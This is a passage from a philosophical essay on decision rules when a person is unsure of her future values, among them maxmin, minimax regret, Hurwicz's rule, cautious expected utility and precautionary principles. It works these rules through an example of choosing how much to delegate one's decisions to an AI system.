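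Bradley argues that some of the replies to Elga have drawbacks of their own. One reason to adopt imprecise credences is that they explain a common pattern of choice first described by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 marbles, 30 red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet that a marble drawn from the urn is red than that it is blue. Many would also rather bet that it is blue or yellow than that it is red or yellow. No single probability for blue justifies both preferences, since the first requires it to be less than a third and the second more than a third.

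Bradley supposes that someone faces Ellsberg's choices one after another, with a separate draw for each. Moss's rule cannot explain a stable preference for the known chances, because the chooser would have to switch credences systematically between the choices. Rules by Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud forbid the pattern, because no single probability function in the set supports the whole sequence. These rules make a person choose as if one probability function governed both choices, which is why they succeed against Elga but fail here. Maxmin expected utility explains Ellsberg's pattern easily, since the lowest expected value of betting on red is a third of the prize and that of betting on blue is zero.

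A defender could deny that the pattern is rational, but Bradley replies that this removes one of the main reasons for adopting imprecise credences. The same attitude appears in the delegation example. If the chooser knew that *q* was 0.5, limited delegation would be best, with a value of 53.75. If she has only a range centred on 0.5, she should refuse under maxmin. Someone who thinks that her ignorance of *q* is a reason to hold back has to accept some version of Ellsberg's pattern.

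### A free trial she would pay to avoid

Vague probabilities can make even a free trial of a new life unwelcome, although trying it first seems sensible for a person who is unsure how she would find it. Suppose the chooser now has a precise credence of 0.5 that she will hold the autonomy function, and uses maxmin expected utility. She plans on limited delegation, which has an expected utility of 53.75. The provider of the system offers her a free month of broad delegation, and she thinks it equally likely that she will feel uneasy or at ease during it.

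She does not know whether unease would be a sign of a lasting attachment to running her own life. It might instead be common among people who adjust well, while those who feel at ease at first come to resent the system later. So she thinks that if she feels uneasy, her chance of ending up with the autonomy function could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and if she feels at ease, it is 1 minus that number. For example, if it is 0.7 after unease, it is 0.3 after ease. The two chances always average 0.5, so her present credence is precise.

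Whichever feeling she has, her credence will then spread to the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8, an effect known as dilation. Under maxmin, she should then refuse, for an expected utility of 50. She can foresee this, and she currently evaluates refusing as 3.75 points worse than limited delegation, so she would give up as much as 3.75 points to avoid a free trial.

Bradley and Steele (2015) address this conflict in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*. It seems irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, yet it also seems that a rational person can have imprecise beliefs. They prefer rules that permit avoiding free evidence to rules that require it. In the trial example, E-admissibility is more lenient than maxmin. All three options are admissible after the month, so she can keep to her plan of limited delegation whatever she feels, and the trial does no harm. The trial could harm her only if she expects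 to apply the security test afterwards, because that test would also lead her to refuse.

The trial in the example fails mainly because she cannot interpret its results. If she knew that unease meant a 0.8 chance of holding the autonomy function and ease meant a 0.2 chance, she would refuse if she felt uneasy and delegate broadly if she felt at ease. Her expected utility would then be 57.5, the average of 50 and 65, so the trial would be worth 3.75 points to her. Before starting, it would help her to ask people who had taken the trial how they felt in the first month and years later. The calculation also assumes that a month of broad delegation reveals her future values without affecting them, which may not be true.

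### Rules that advise against themselves

A rule that does badly with Elga's bets and the free trial might do well in other situations. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, therefore tests a decision rule by applying it to the choice of which rule to use when a person doesn't know what choices she will face. Pettigrew calls a rule self-undermining if it rules out its own use, and argues that such a rule cannot be correct. This is because a correct rule would never forbid what is permissible, and using the correct rule must be permissible.

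Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, show that maxmin expected utility fails this test. They use Ellsberg's urn with prizes of £10, and add £1 for certain to each of the two bets with unknown chances. Someone who follows maxmin still prefers the bets with known chances. Suppose she must leave instructions before she learns which pair of bets she will face, and each pair is equally likely. Whatever colour comes up, an instruction to take the known chances has an average value of £5, and an instruction to take the unknown chances has an average value of £6. Maxmin therefore ranks the second instruction higher. So she would tell a stockbroker or any other agent not to use maxmin, although she would use it when choosing in person.

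The failure depends on which choices she expects to face. If she thought she was equally likely to face a choice between refusing and limited delegation or one between refusing and broad delegation, with *q* from 0.2 to 0.8, maxmin would require her to refuse in both cases, and that plan would also satisfy maxmin in advance. But Pettigrew and colleagues extend their result to a wide class of expectations about future choices. They make the same objection to rules that accommodate Allais's preferences, including Buchak's.

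A defender of maxmin can say that a person is in a different situation when planning than when choosing, because the unknown chances cancel out only until she knows which bets she will face. This explains why the advice changes but not which advice she should follow, and maxmin would recommend that she bind herself in advance if she could.

E-admissibility and maximality do better, because they always approve of at least some of the ways of choosing that they allow. But E-admissibility requires a person to coordinate her choices. With the two possible menus just described, it allows her to refuse limited delegation if only that is offered, since *q* may be above 0.64, and to accept broad delegation if only that is offered, since *q* may be below 0.4. It forbids her to plan on doing both, because no single value of *q* supports the whole plan. Maximality permits this plan, although Pettigrew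 and colleagues show that it too requires coordination when a person's expectations are precise and cover enough possible choices.

She also may not settle such matters by picking at random among the options that E-admissibility permits. In effect she has to select one credence from her range and plan by it, which is close to Pettigrew's advice for people whose evidence only narrows *q* to a range. The authors leave open how far the two positions still differ. One difference is that a person who follows E-admissibility can regard her options as incomparable while planning as though they were comparable.

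## Maximin, minimax regret and caution across possible future values

A credal set still requires some evidence about how likely each candidate function is. Someone with no predecessors to learn from may be unable to defend even a wide range for *q*. She can still list the functions and their scores, and a few decision rules need nothing more. Most of these rules date from around 1950. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, cites Abraham Wald, Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Savage for them, and recalls that maximin and its relatives prevailed for about a decade, until theorists saw how often they led to unacceptable decisions.

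### Worst scores, largest regrets and a weight for optimism

Maximin selects the option whose lowest score is highest. In the delegation example, the lowest scores are 50 for refusing, 40 for limited delegation and 5 for broad delegation, so the chooser refuses.

In minimax regret, an option's regret under each function is the best score available in that column minus the option's own score. This measure doesn't require her to feel regret.

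| Option | Autonomy function | Mixed function | Results function | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Limited delegation | 10 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Broad delegation | 45 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

The rule selects limited delegation because it has the smallest worst regret. Refusing does badly because the rule counts a missed opportunity in the same way as a harm. If limited delegation were not available, the rule would even select broad delegation over refusing, since their worst regrets would be 45 and 50, although broad delegation has by far the lowest score in the example. In that case minimax regret, which people sometimes describe as a cautious rule, would lead her to choose the riskiest arrangement.

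Hurwicz's rule mixes the best and worst scores. The chooser picks a number *a* between 0 and 1 to express her optimism, and values each option at

*a* × (best score) + (1 − *a*) × (worst score).

This is maximin when *a* = 0 and maximax, which ranks options only by their best score, when *a* = 1. Refusing is worth 50 whatever *a* is, limited delegation is worth 40 + 35*a*, and broad delegation is worth 5 + 95*a*. She should refuse if *a* is below about 0.29, choose limited delegation if it is between about 0.29 and 0.58, and delegate broadly if it is above that.

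The number *a* is not a probability, because it weights the best score, whichever function that score comes from. Hurwicz's rule also ignores every score between the best and the worst. Suppose she added ten candidate functions, each scoring refusing at 50, limited delegation at 74 and broad delegation at 6. With *a* = 0.7, the rule would still select broad delegation, by 71.5 to 64.5.

These rules have a clear advantage over treating the functions as equally likely, because their verdicts don't depend on how finely she divides her possible selves. When she split the results function into two versions with the same scores, the verdict changed under equal likelihood. It would not change under any of the three rules, since a duplicate column adds no new worst score, best score or regret.

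Minimax regret is sensitive to the list of options. Suppose she could also join a commune that bans automated decisions, which would score 95 under the autonomy function, 10 under the mixed function and 0 under the results function. The commune's largest regret is 100, so she would not join it. But adding it raises the largest regret of limited delegation to 55, while that of refusing stays at 50, so the rule now selects refusing. One possible defence is that she learns from the commune how much an autonomy-loving self might miss. It is still odd that an option she rejects outright should change her choice between two others. Maximin avoids this problem because adding an option does not change the worst scores of the existing ones.

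### When the choice settles the values

All these calculations assume that she might come to hold any of the three functions, whatever she chooses. Suppose instead that refusing would certainly leave her with the autonomy function, limited delegation with the mixed function and broad delegation with the results function. Each option then has only one possible score (50, 60 and 100 respectively), so maximin favours broad delegation.

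Minimax regret does not favor any option in this case. Whichever option she takes, the person she becomes will rank it first or joint first, so every regret is zero. She would be like Ullmann-Margalit's reluctant father, who became boring and was happy about it. Maximin selects an option only by comparing how well off the different selves are, and she has little reason to trust that comparison because it relies on a convention that sets the value of refusing at 50.

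If there were also some chance that she would keep the autonomy function after delegating broadly, the worst score of broad delegation would fall from 100 to 5. Maximin would then select limited delegation instead, however small that chance was.

### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's conditions

Harsanyi thinks this kind of jump shows what is wrong with the rule. He imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job, she would have to fly there the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore requires her to stay, however small the chance of a crash and however much she wants the better job. Anyone who followed the rule consistently could not cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married, since each could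 end in disaster. Harsanyi finds it extremely irrational to let conduct depend wholly on a possible misfortune, however unlikely one thinks it is.

His target was John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Rawls argues that people in this situation, which he calls the original position, would use maximin and so judge institutions by how the worst-off person fares. They also do not know their own conceptions of the good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. In that respect they resemble someone facing a transformative choice. They do not have to compare values, because Rawls assumes that each wants an adequate share of primary social goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income.

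Rawls thought maximin plausible only for unusual decisions, in which the chooser has no probabilities or very unreliable ones, cares little for anything she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and has other options that could turn out in ways she could hardly accept. The case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree. The Chicago job doesn't fit, because the traveller knows that a crash is very unlikely and cares a great deal about the better job. So the example refutes maximin as a general rule but not the restricted version that Rawls defended.

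Harsanyi also answers the restricted version. He claims that maximin is reasonable only where the option it selects has an expected utility as high, or almost as high, as any other. In the delegation example, he would accept refusing only if *q* were above, or slightly below, about 0.64. On this view, Rawls's conditions merely pick out cases in which maximin and expected utility roughly agree. But Harsanyi's test requires probabilities, so he and Rawls disagree about whether a rational person can ever be without them. Examples with known or obviously tiny probabilities cannot settle that disagreement.

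Harsanyi also attacks maximin as a principle of justice. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under a rule that favours the worst-off person, the patient with cancer gets the drug, but Harsanyi thinks common sense favours the other patient. Some readers will side with the cancer patient, who actually exists and may have a claim to priority. That defence does not apply to one person's possible future selves, because only one of them will ever exist. If the chooser never comes to hold the autonomy function, she has treated nobody unfairly by neglecting it, so she has to defend maximin as prudent rather than fair.

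### Checking the conditions against a change of values

People who are among the first to make a choice may well have no probabilities for their later values. A prospective parent usually has some, even if Moss is right that survey figures do not amount to knowledge. Someone whose evidence supports a range of probabilities need not discard it, and can use maxmin expected utility or another rule for credal sets.

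The condition about gains causes more trouble, because it is unclear whose interest in the gains should count. Suppose she now holds the autonomy function. She may care little about the extra 50 points that broad delegation would bring her results self. But if she decides by her present function, she doesn't need maximin, since that function already ranks refusing first. If she takes seriously that she may come to judge her life by another function, the condition must also hold for the selves who would hold those functions, and her results self would care very much about the 50 points. The condition would hold for every candidate self only if none stood to gain much, for example if the highest score for either kind of delegation were 52.

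A score of 5 might well describe a life she could hardly accept, but a score of 40, compared with 50 for refusing, doesn't. So even if she waives the condition about gains, the remaining conditions support caution about broad delegation but give her little reason to reject limited delegation.

What counts as unacceptable also depends on which of the chooser's selves is judging. Under broad delegation, she would be miserable and know why if she kept her love of independence, and content if she lost it. But her earlier self might dread that contentment, as a person might dread becoming a happy vampire. The table scores the contented outcome at 100 and leaves out the dread. To include it, she would have to give her present values some weight, as Pettigrew's averaging does.

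### Gardiner's principle and which selves are realistic

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner thinks people should take precautions against the worst case when all three of Rawls's conditions hold. His *A core precautionary principle* (2006) illustrates this with a choice between two options whose outcomes have unknown probabilities. The first leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the second leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects the second, which seems right because an extra $50 matters so little beside the risk of being shot.

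He believes climate change qualifies. The climate system is so complex that nobody has reliable probabilities for the damage, the damage may be catastrophic, and the expense of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that the principle captures people's intuitions about such cases. It proposes instead a handful of precautionary practices from navigation that do not form a scale from weak to strong. Ullmann-Margalit's advice to take small, reversible steps is a practice of this sort, and it can be sensible without following from any rule about worst cases.

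Gardiner also limits his principle to realistic outcomes. Jeroen Hopster notes that other defenders of precaution make the same demand under other names, such as Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". The demand matters a great deal for changes of value, because a person can imagine becoming almost anyone. Suppose the chooser adds a fourth function, under which she would feel humiliated by any reliance on a machine. It scores refusing at 50, limited delegation at −10 and broad delegation at −20. The largest regrets for these options become 50, 60 and 70 respectively, so the choice under minimax regret changes from limited delegation to refusing, as does the choice under Hurwicz's rule with *a* = 0.5.

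She therefore has to decide which selves are serious possibilities. This looks like a judgement of probability, which she was supposed to be unable to make, though it is coarser because she only has to sort the selves into those that count and those that don't. But counting or excluding a single self can change which option the rules select. If she is unsure whether the humiliated self counts, she is unsure what to choose, and a pioneer has the least evidence for settling the question.

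### Sunstein on maximin without probabilities

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends maximin for a limited class of cases. Economists have long objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow it. Sunstein thinks this objection fails under Knightian uncertainty, where people cannot assign probabilities to outcomes. The objection is stronger when people know the range a probability falls in. If the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, an unqualified maximin rule still requires them to eliminate that risk.

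Some economists argue that probabilities are always available, because an observer can infer them from people's choices. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, yet the dogs still face uncertainty. He concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation. It may be more common when people try to predict their own later values, because often nobody else's experience is a close guide.

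If the case for maximin rests on unknown probabilities, it disappears once they are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance is a better foundation for worst-case reasoning than aversion to unknown probabilities. In the delegation example, a good survey might establish that *q* is 0.2. Someone who was cautious only because she didn't know *q* could then maximise expected utility and delegate broadly, while someone who is cautious about risk itself, with the risk function *p*², would still prefer limited delegation.

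Sunstein mainly objects that Rawls's conditions make maximin nearly trivial. If people can remove a danger of catastrophe and give up almost nothing, they don't need a principle to decide. In most real cases, they would have to give up a lot. Removing the worst cases associated with artificial intelligence, for instance, would also remove large gains in health, safety and wealth. He therefore asks how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much people would lose by avoiding the worse one.

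He compares an option that could yield 10 or −5 with one that could yield 15 or −6. Maximin selects the first. That choice is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if that difference hardly matters and the one between 10 and 15 matters a lot. His questions apply to each pair of options in the delegation example.

| Pair of options | Gap between worst scores | Gap between best scores |
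|---|---|---|
| Refuse and limited delegation | 10 | 25 |
| Refuse and broad delegation | 45 | 50 |
| Limited and broad delegation | 35 | 25 |

The case for caution is strong only in the choice between limited and broad delegation. The worst outcome of limited delegation is 35 points better than that of broad delegation, and its best outcome is 25 points worse. If she compares these two gaps, she is using Hurwicz's rule with *a* = 0.5, which ranks limited delegation first at 57.5, broad delegation second at 52.5 and refusing last at 50. Sunstein does not propose a fixed weight and leaves the hardest cases to judgement, but he says that people must be able to tell roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. That requires a common scale, which is very hard to find for a person's possible selves.

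He gives another reason for restraint, which applies across many decisions. A society that spent heavily to remove each of a long list of uncertain catastrophes could have nothing left for harms that are merely very bad but quite likely. Similarly, a person who applied maximin to every transformative choice would decline the child, the marriage, the move abroad and the delegation, each to avoid a worst case. The life resulting from all those refusals may have bad cases of its own.

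Sunstein concludes that rationality neither clearly requires nor forbids maximin. It makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and caution does not require extreme sacrifices. He finds some indirect support in experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer on how to distribute goods. Most participants chose the highest average with a guaranteed floor over maximizing either the average alone or the position of the worst off. Sunstein finds it plausible that sensible people would treat precautions similarly, guarding against especially bad outcomes without always choosing maximin.

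### Caution about one's own utility function

Economists have a different model of caution, made for people who are unsure of their own values. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, suppose that a person has a set of utility functions over money and doesn't know which to use. For a given gamble, she works out under each function the certain sum that would be exactly as good as the gamble. Economists call this sum its certainty equivalent. She then values the gamble at the lowest of these sums. If *c*(*p*, *v*) is the certainty equivalent of gamble *p* under function *v*, and *W* is her set of functions, the value of the gamble is

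V(*p*) = min *c*(*p*, *v*), taken over every *v* in *W*.

Someone offered an even chance of $0 or $10,000 might feel that the gamble is worth between $3,500 and $4,500 to her. If she is cautious, she will pay no more than $3,500 for it. A guaranteed $3,500 is worth $3,500 under every utility function, so caution never lowers the value of a guaranteed amount.

This is enough to explain a relative of the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with the chances cut to a quarter, so expected utility does not allow both preferences. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce them with two functions. One values the 80 per cent gamble at about $2,904, less than the certain $3,000, while the other values it at slightly more than $3,000. For the second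 pair, the second function gives the lower values, $535 for the chance of $4,000 and $530 for the chance of $3,000. Buchak explains such choices by the weight people give to probabilities, whereas here the person takes the probabilities at face value and is unsure only of her utilities.

In *Caution and Reference Effects* (2024), the same three economists extend the model to goods other than money and measure every option as a change from what the person already has. Their example is a mug that is worth $1 under one of her functions and $2 under the other. If she buys it for *z* dollars, the change is worth 1 − *z* under the first function and 2 − *z* under the second. The lower figure is 1 − *z*, so she will pay at most $1. If she already owns the mug and sells it for *r* dollars, the change is worth *r* − 1 or *r* − 2. The lower figure is *r* − 2, so she will not sell for less than $2.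 The two prices differ because the worst case when she buys is that the mug is worth little, while the worst case when she sells is that it is worth a lot.

Psychologists call this gap between buying and selling prices the endowment effect, and usually explain it by saying that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. The mug example can be explained without this asymmetry. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point to evidence that fits their account better. People who show the endowment effect are not especially likely to turn down even bets, though they should be if a dislike of losses caused both. The effect is also weaker for familiar goods, and information about a good's value can shrink it. This evidence concerns mugs and similar goods, so it supports the model for uncertain trade-offs in general, but only by analogy for uncertainty about later selves.

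### Caution on both sides of a choice

In the delegation example, suppose a point is worth $100 a year to the chooser under each of her three functions. If she currently makes her own decisions, a move to limited delegation would be worth −$1,000, +$1,000 or +$2,500 a year, depending on the function. A cautious person values the move at the lowest of these, −$1,000. The table gives this lowest value for every possible move.

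| Present arrangement | Move to refusing | Move to limited delegation | Move to broad delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | – | −$1,000 | −$4,500 |
| Limited delegation | −$2,500 | – | −$3,500 |
| Broad delegation | −$5,000 | −$2,500 | – |

Every entry is negative, so she stays with whichever option she already has. As with the mug, the price depends on which option she starts with. She would need $1,000 a year to accept limited delegation, but once she had it, she would need $2,500 a year to give it up.

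Maximin applied to the scores, by contrast, ignores her starting point, so she should refuse broad delegation whether she now makes her own decisions or already delegates broadly. Caution about changes protects the status quo in both directions, much as the inertia rule does, though it also penalizes each move. A company that enrolled its customers in broad delegation by default could therefore keep even the cautious ones, because they would see the worst case in going back. A cautious person who drifted into broad delegation could stay for the same reason.

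Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues consider replacing the lowest value with a weighted average of the lowest and highest, which would be Hurwicz's rule applied to money values, because always taking the lowest may seem too pessimistic. They answer that the set contains only functions the person takes seriously, and that she can be mildly pessimistic by moving all the functions towards one of them. Suppose the chooser treats the mixed function as her best guess and moves each of the others four-fifths of the way towards it. If she currently makes her own decisions, she would value limited delegation at +$600 and broad delegation at −$100, so she would accept limited delegation. If she started from broad delegation, she would stay there, because returning to limited delegation could cost her $500.

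### What a common good does for the scale problem

Valuing everything in money removes part of the difficulty of comparing selves. A certainty equivalent compares a gamble with a sum of money under a single utility function, so changing that function's zero or unit doesn't affect it. The number of dollars a move is worth to her results self therefore doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero and unit chosen for the results column.

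To compare the amounts across functions, the rule treats a dollar as equally important in all of them. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of money is not neutral. Another good would serve equally well only if the person were certain of its price in money, as with euros and dollars. Suppose an hour of free time is worth $100 to the chooser under the autonomy function but only $20 under the results function. She has limited delegation, and the provider is about to withdraw it. In money, the worst value is −$2,500 for refusing (under the results function) and −$3,500 for broad delegation (under the autonomy function), so she should go back to making her own decisions. In free time, these become −125 hours and −35 hours, so she should delegate broadly.

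A common good also does not show how well off each self would be. The model avoids comparing levels of well-being by leaving them out, so a loss of $2,500 counts the same for a thriving self as for a wretched one. In a transformative choice, the good must also be one that every self the chooser might become would still want. Someone who enters a monastery may stop caring about money, and no sum could then measure what she had gained or lost. Rawls could rely on primary goods because he assumed that everyone wants them, whatever else they value.

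## Precautionary principles applied to changes of value

Maximin applies to every choice, even one whose worst outcome is only mildly disappointing. A precautionary principle applies only when something serious might go wrong, and it calls for protection before anyone has proved that it will. These principles developed in environmental and health policy, where regulators had repeatedly ignored early warnings, such as those about asbestos and lung disease, because nobody had yet proved a causal link. By the time someone did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

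The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known statements. Under the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up the stronger Wingspread statement in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on those who propose an activity.

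### Harm, evidence and remedy

Most versions of the precautionary principle have three parts. The damage condition describes the harm that triggers the principle, the knowledge condition sets how much evidence of that harm is required, and the remedy is what people should then do. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes a version from the philosopher Daniel Steel. The harm is a catastrophe, the evidence is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity could cause one, and the remedy is to phase out or significantly restrict the activity.

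For a person deciding how much to delegate to an AI system, the harm might be ending up in a life she can hardly bear. The evidence might be reports of people this has happened to, and the remedy might be to refuse or limit delegation. Randall, who wrote a book on risk and precaution, thinks a remedy should also produce evidence about the threat, and that people may adopt such a remedy on weaker grounds. This is a reason to limit delegation rather than refuse it, because she would learn something about living with the system.

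Writing on precaution mostly concerns scientific uncertainty, such as whether a chemical causes cancer. Resnik also describes "axiological uncertainty" about how to measure values and weigh them against each other. The chooser faces both kinds, because she does not know how well the system would manage her affairs and cannot be sure how the scores in the three columns compare.

### Decision rules, standards of evidence and the burden of proof

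Philosophers disagree about what a precautionary principle is for. Some use it as a decision rule, which selects or excludes options. Others use it as a standard of evidence for accepting claims, or as a procedure for assigning the burden of proof.

The case for a special standard of evidence starts from two kinds of error, reporting an effect that does not exist and missing one that does. Scientists normally take most care to avoid the first. Many writers think regulators should prefer false alarms, because missing a real effect may allow a dangerous substance onto the market. Critics object that always giving extra weight to bad news distorts one's picture of the world. Toxicologists avoid this problem by using a default limit without claiming that it is the true one. They divide the dose that seems acceptable in animals by a safety factor, usually 100, and use the result as the limit for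 people until they have better information.

The chooser could treat *q*, her credence that she will come to hold the autonomy function, in the same way. If a survey suggested that *q* was 0.2, she might double it for this decision. Expected utility would then favour limited over broad delegation. She would not have to believe the doubled figure, and she should not use it to bet on what she will become. The weakness of this method is that she has no established practice for choosing between doubling the figure and multiplying it by four.

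Defenders of reversing the burden of proof only want proponents of an activity to meet some agreed standard, though people sometimes think the reversal bars any action until it is proved safe with certainty. Arcuri adds that the reversal gives proponents a reason to gather information, while a rule of "safe until proven otherwise" can give them a reason not to. This argument applies well to delegation, because a company that runs such a system can observe thousands of customers, while the chooser can observe hardly any.

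But the company could easily meet a careless standard with a survey of contented long-term customers. Like the enthusiasm of Paul's vampires, their contentment may only reflect values they acquired through the change. A study that followed people from before they delegated, including those who later stopped, would provide better evidence.

A government might require such evidence, but it would need a different justification for banning broad delegation. One defence of precautionary regulation extends the harm principle, under which a state may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. The principle normally covers harms that the victims did not voluntarily accept. Someone who delegates her own decisions has accepted the risk, unless her later self counts as another person who never agreed to it.

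### What counts as damage when values change

The change itself might be the damage. Suppose the chooser now holds the autonomy function. If losing her attachment to running her own life is a harm, broad delegation threatens to harm her even if she would end up contented, with a score of 100. This view makes sense of the dread of becoming a happy vampire. However, education, friendship and parenthood also change people's values, and a person who treated every such change as damage would have to avoid much of what makes lives better. Refusing to delegate would not keep her values fixed either, because people's values also change when they keep their lives as they are. It is more plausible to object only to some changes, such as those that a person does not understand while they are happening. This objection concerns how her values change, so she would need to know how the system affects them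 before she could apply it.

The damage might instead be a bad result by her present values. If she now holds the autonomy function, broad delegation scores 5 whoever she becomes. The harm is then certain, so she can reject broad delegation without a principle for uncertain harms. If she now holds the results function, broad delegation scores 100 and she has nothing to guard against.

If outcomes are judged by her later values, the harm occurs only if she delegates broadly and then holds the autonomy function. This outcome is uncertain, so precaution can make a difference. The drawback is that an option can count as safer because it changes her more thoroughly. If a system reliably removed its users' wish for independence, none of them would score 5.

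She could combine the last two measures and reject any option that might be terrible by her present values or by values she might come to have. If she now holds the autonomy function, she would then reject broad delegation even if it were certain to make her happy. If she now holds the mixed function, broad delegation would score 60 by her present values, so only her later values could rule it out. The table covers only later values, and the rest of the example measures damage by them.

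### A floor under every outcome

In 2003, the philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a precautionary rule that removes every option with any chance of an outcome worse than some fixed level. The chooser then needs a second rule to choose among the options that remain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Peterson's rule a "transformative" decision rule because it turns one decision problem into another. This use of the term is unrelated to transformative experience.

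Suppose the chooser rules out any option that could score below 20. This floor excludes broad delegation, which would score 5 under the autonomy function. If she then compares refusing and limited delegation by expected utility, she will choose limited delegation as long as *q* is below about 0.64. Any floor above 5 and no higher than 40 would leave the same two options. Under maximin, which is more cautious, she would refuse.

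The floor protects her, but not delegating broadly lowers her expected utility by 3 points at *q* = 0.2. The loss grows to about 12 points at *q* = 0.01, because the floor excludes broad delegation however unlikely the bad outcome is.

So far, nothing terrible can happen to her if she refuses. Now suppose she might have a serious illness that she would overlook. A system in charge of her medical care would find it early, and one that handled only her insurance might detect it late, from her claims. This possibility adds a fourth column to the table. To keep the table small, assume that if she is ill, her score for each option does not depend on what she comes to value.

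| Option | Autonomy function | Mixed function | Results function | Overlooked illness | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited delegation | 40 | 60 | 75 | 30 | 30 |
| Broad delegation | 5 | 60 | 100 | 70 | 5 |

The floor of 20 now excludes both refusing and broad delegation. This leaves only limited delegation, so there is no need to compare expected utilities. Maximin also switches from refusing to limited delegation, because limited delegation's lowest score, 30, is higher than the lowest score of any other option.

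If limited delegation scored 15 in the fourth column, every option would risk a score below 20, so she would not be allowed to choose any of them. Maximin would still select limited delegation, because its lowest score of 15 would be higher than the other options' lowest scores of 5 and 0.

### Symmetry, comparability, possibility and framing

Hansson's *The Limits of Precaution* (1997) treats maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle and reaches four conclusions about it, all of which also apply to the floor.

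The first is that people must apply precaution symmetrically. If the chooser examines the dangers of delegating, she must also examine the dangers of refusing, and the fourth column shows how much difference this can make. Hansson's example of a dying lake shows the same thing for a remedy. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm the animals that drink from it. Some experts think the treatment would save the lake, others that the lake will recover with or without it, and others that it will die either way. If the lake's death has a value of −12 and the harm to animals −5, the worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it. Maximin therefore favours doing nothing, and Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice.

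Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret as a formal version of precaution because it gives some weight to benefits people miss out on. It favours treating the lake, since the largest regret is 5 for treating it and 7 for leaving it alone. In the delegation example with the fourth column, both rules select limited delegation.

Hansson's second conclusion is that precaution is possible only when people can compare outcomes well enough to tell which is worst. The floor depends on such comparisons too. In the original three-column table, if every autonomy score were 30 points higher, broad delegation would score at least 35 and pass.

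But she may be able to use a floor without a full common scale. She could ask whether each of her possible selves would find the life in question unbearable by that self's own standards, without deciding whether the autonomy self's 5 was worse than the results self's 50. "Unbearable" would still have to mean about the same thing for each self. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) similarly points out that drawing a substantive line between catastrophic and other outcomes involves strong assumptions about how well people can measure value.

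Hansson also concludes that people must leave out far-fetched scenarios, and that it is hard to find a principled way to do this. Peterson's 2003 rule covers any outcome with a non-zero probability, so it would rule out almost every option, including refusing. Most later versions cover only real possibilities. For Resnik, a threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as precedents, analogies or its fit with what people already know. A plausible threat may still be very improbable. A pioneer has no precedents for what delegation does to people's values, so she would have to rely on analogies, such as people who have handed their affairs to a trustee or a religious order.

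Regulators often ignore risks below a numerical cut-off, known as a *de minimis* threshold. If the chooser does the same, a tiny change in her credence can change how she will live. Suppose she ignores any chance of less than 1 per cent. If *q* is 0.011, the floor excludes broad delegation and she chooses limited delegation, with an expected utility of 67.2. If *q* is 0.009, she delegates broadly, with an expected utility of 79.3.

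What the cut-off permits also depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose *q* is 0.015, so broad delegation is not allowed. She then notices that the autonomy function could take two forms, each with a probability of 0.0075. Under one she would mind most about losing control of her money, and under the other she would mind most about her work. If she applies the cut-off to each form separately, she ignores both and may delegate broadly. She can avoid this by applying the cut-off to the total chance that an option will score below 20.

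Hansson's last conclusion, which concerns framing, is that local cautiousness may add up to global incautiousness. Suppose limited delegation means handing over ten matters, and the system can notice the illness only if it handles all ten. If she considers one matter and assumes she will keep the others, handing it over lowers her score by a point and does not help her if she is ill. Her worst score falls from 0 to −1, so maximin requires her to keep it. She can reason the same way about each matter and end up delegating none, with a worst score of 0. If she had considered the ten together, she would have seen that handing them all over had a worst score of 30.

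The same thing can happen in the other direction. Someone who counts a loss as serious only if it exceeds 10 points in one step could go from refusing to broad delegation in nine steps, each a loss of 5 points for her autonomy self. This is the drifting that worried Ullmann-Margalit, and a floor prevents it only if she applies it to the outcome the steps lead to.

### Proportionality

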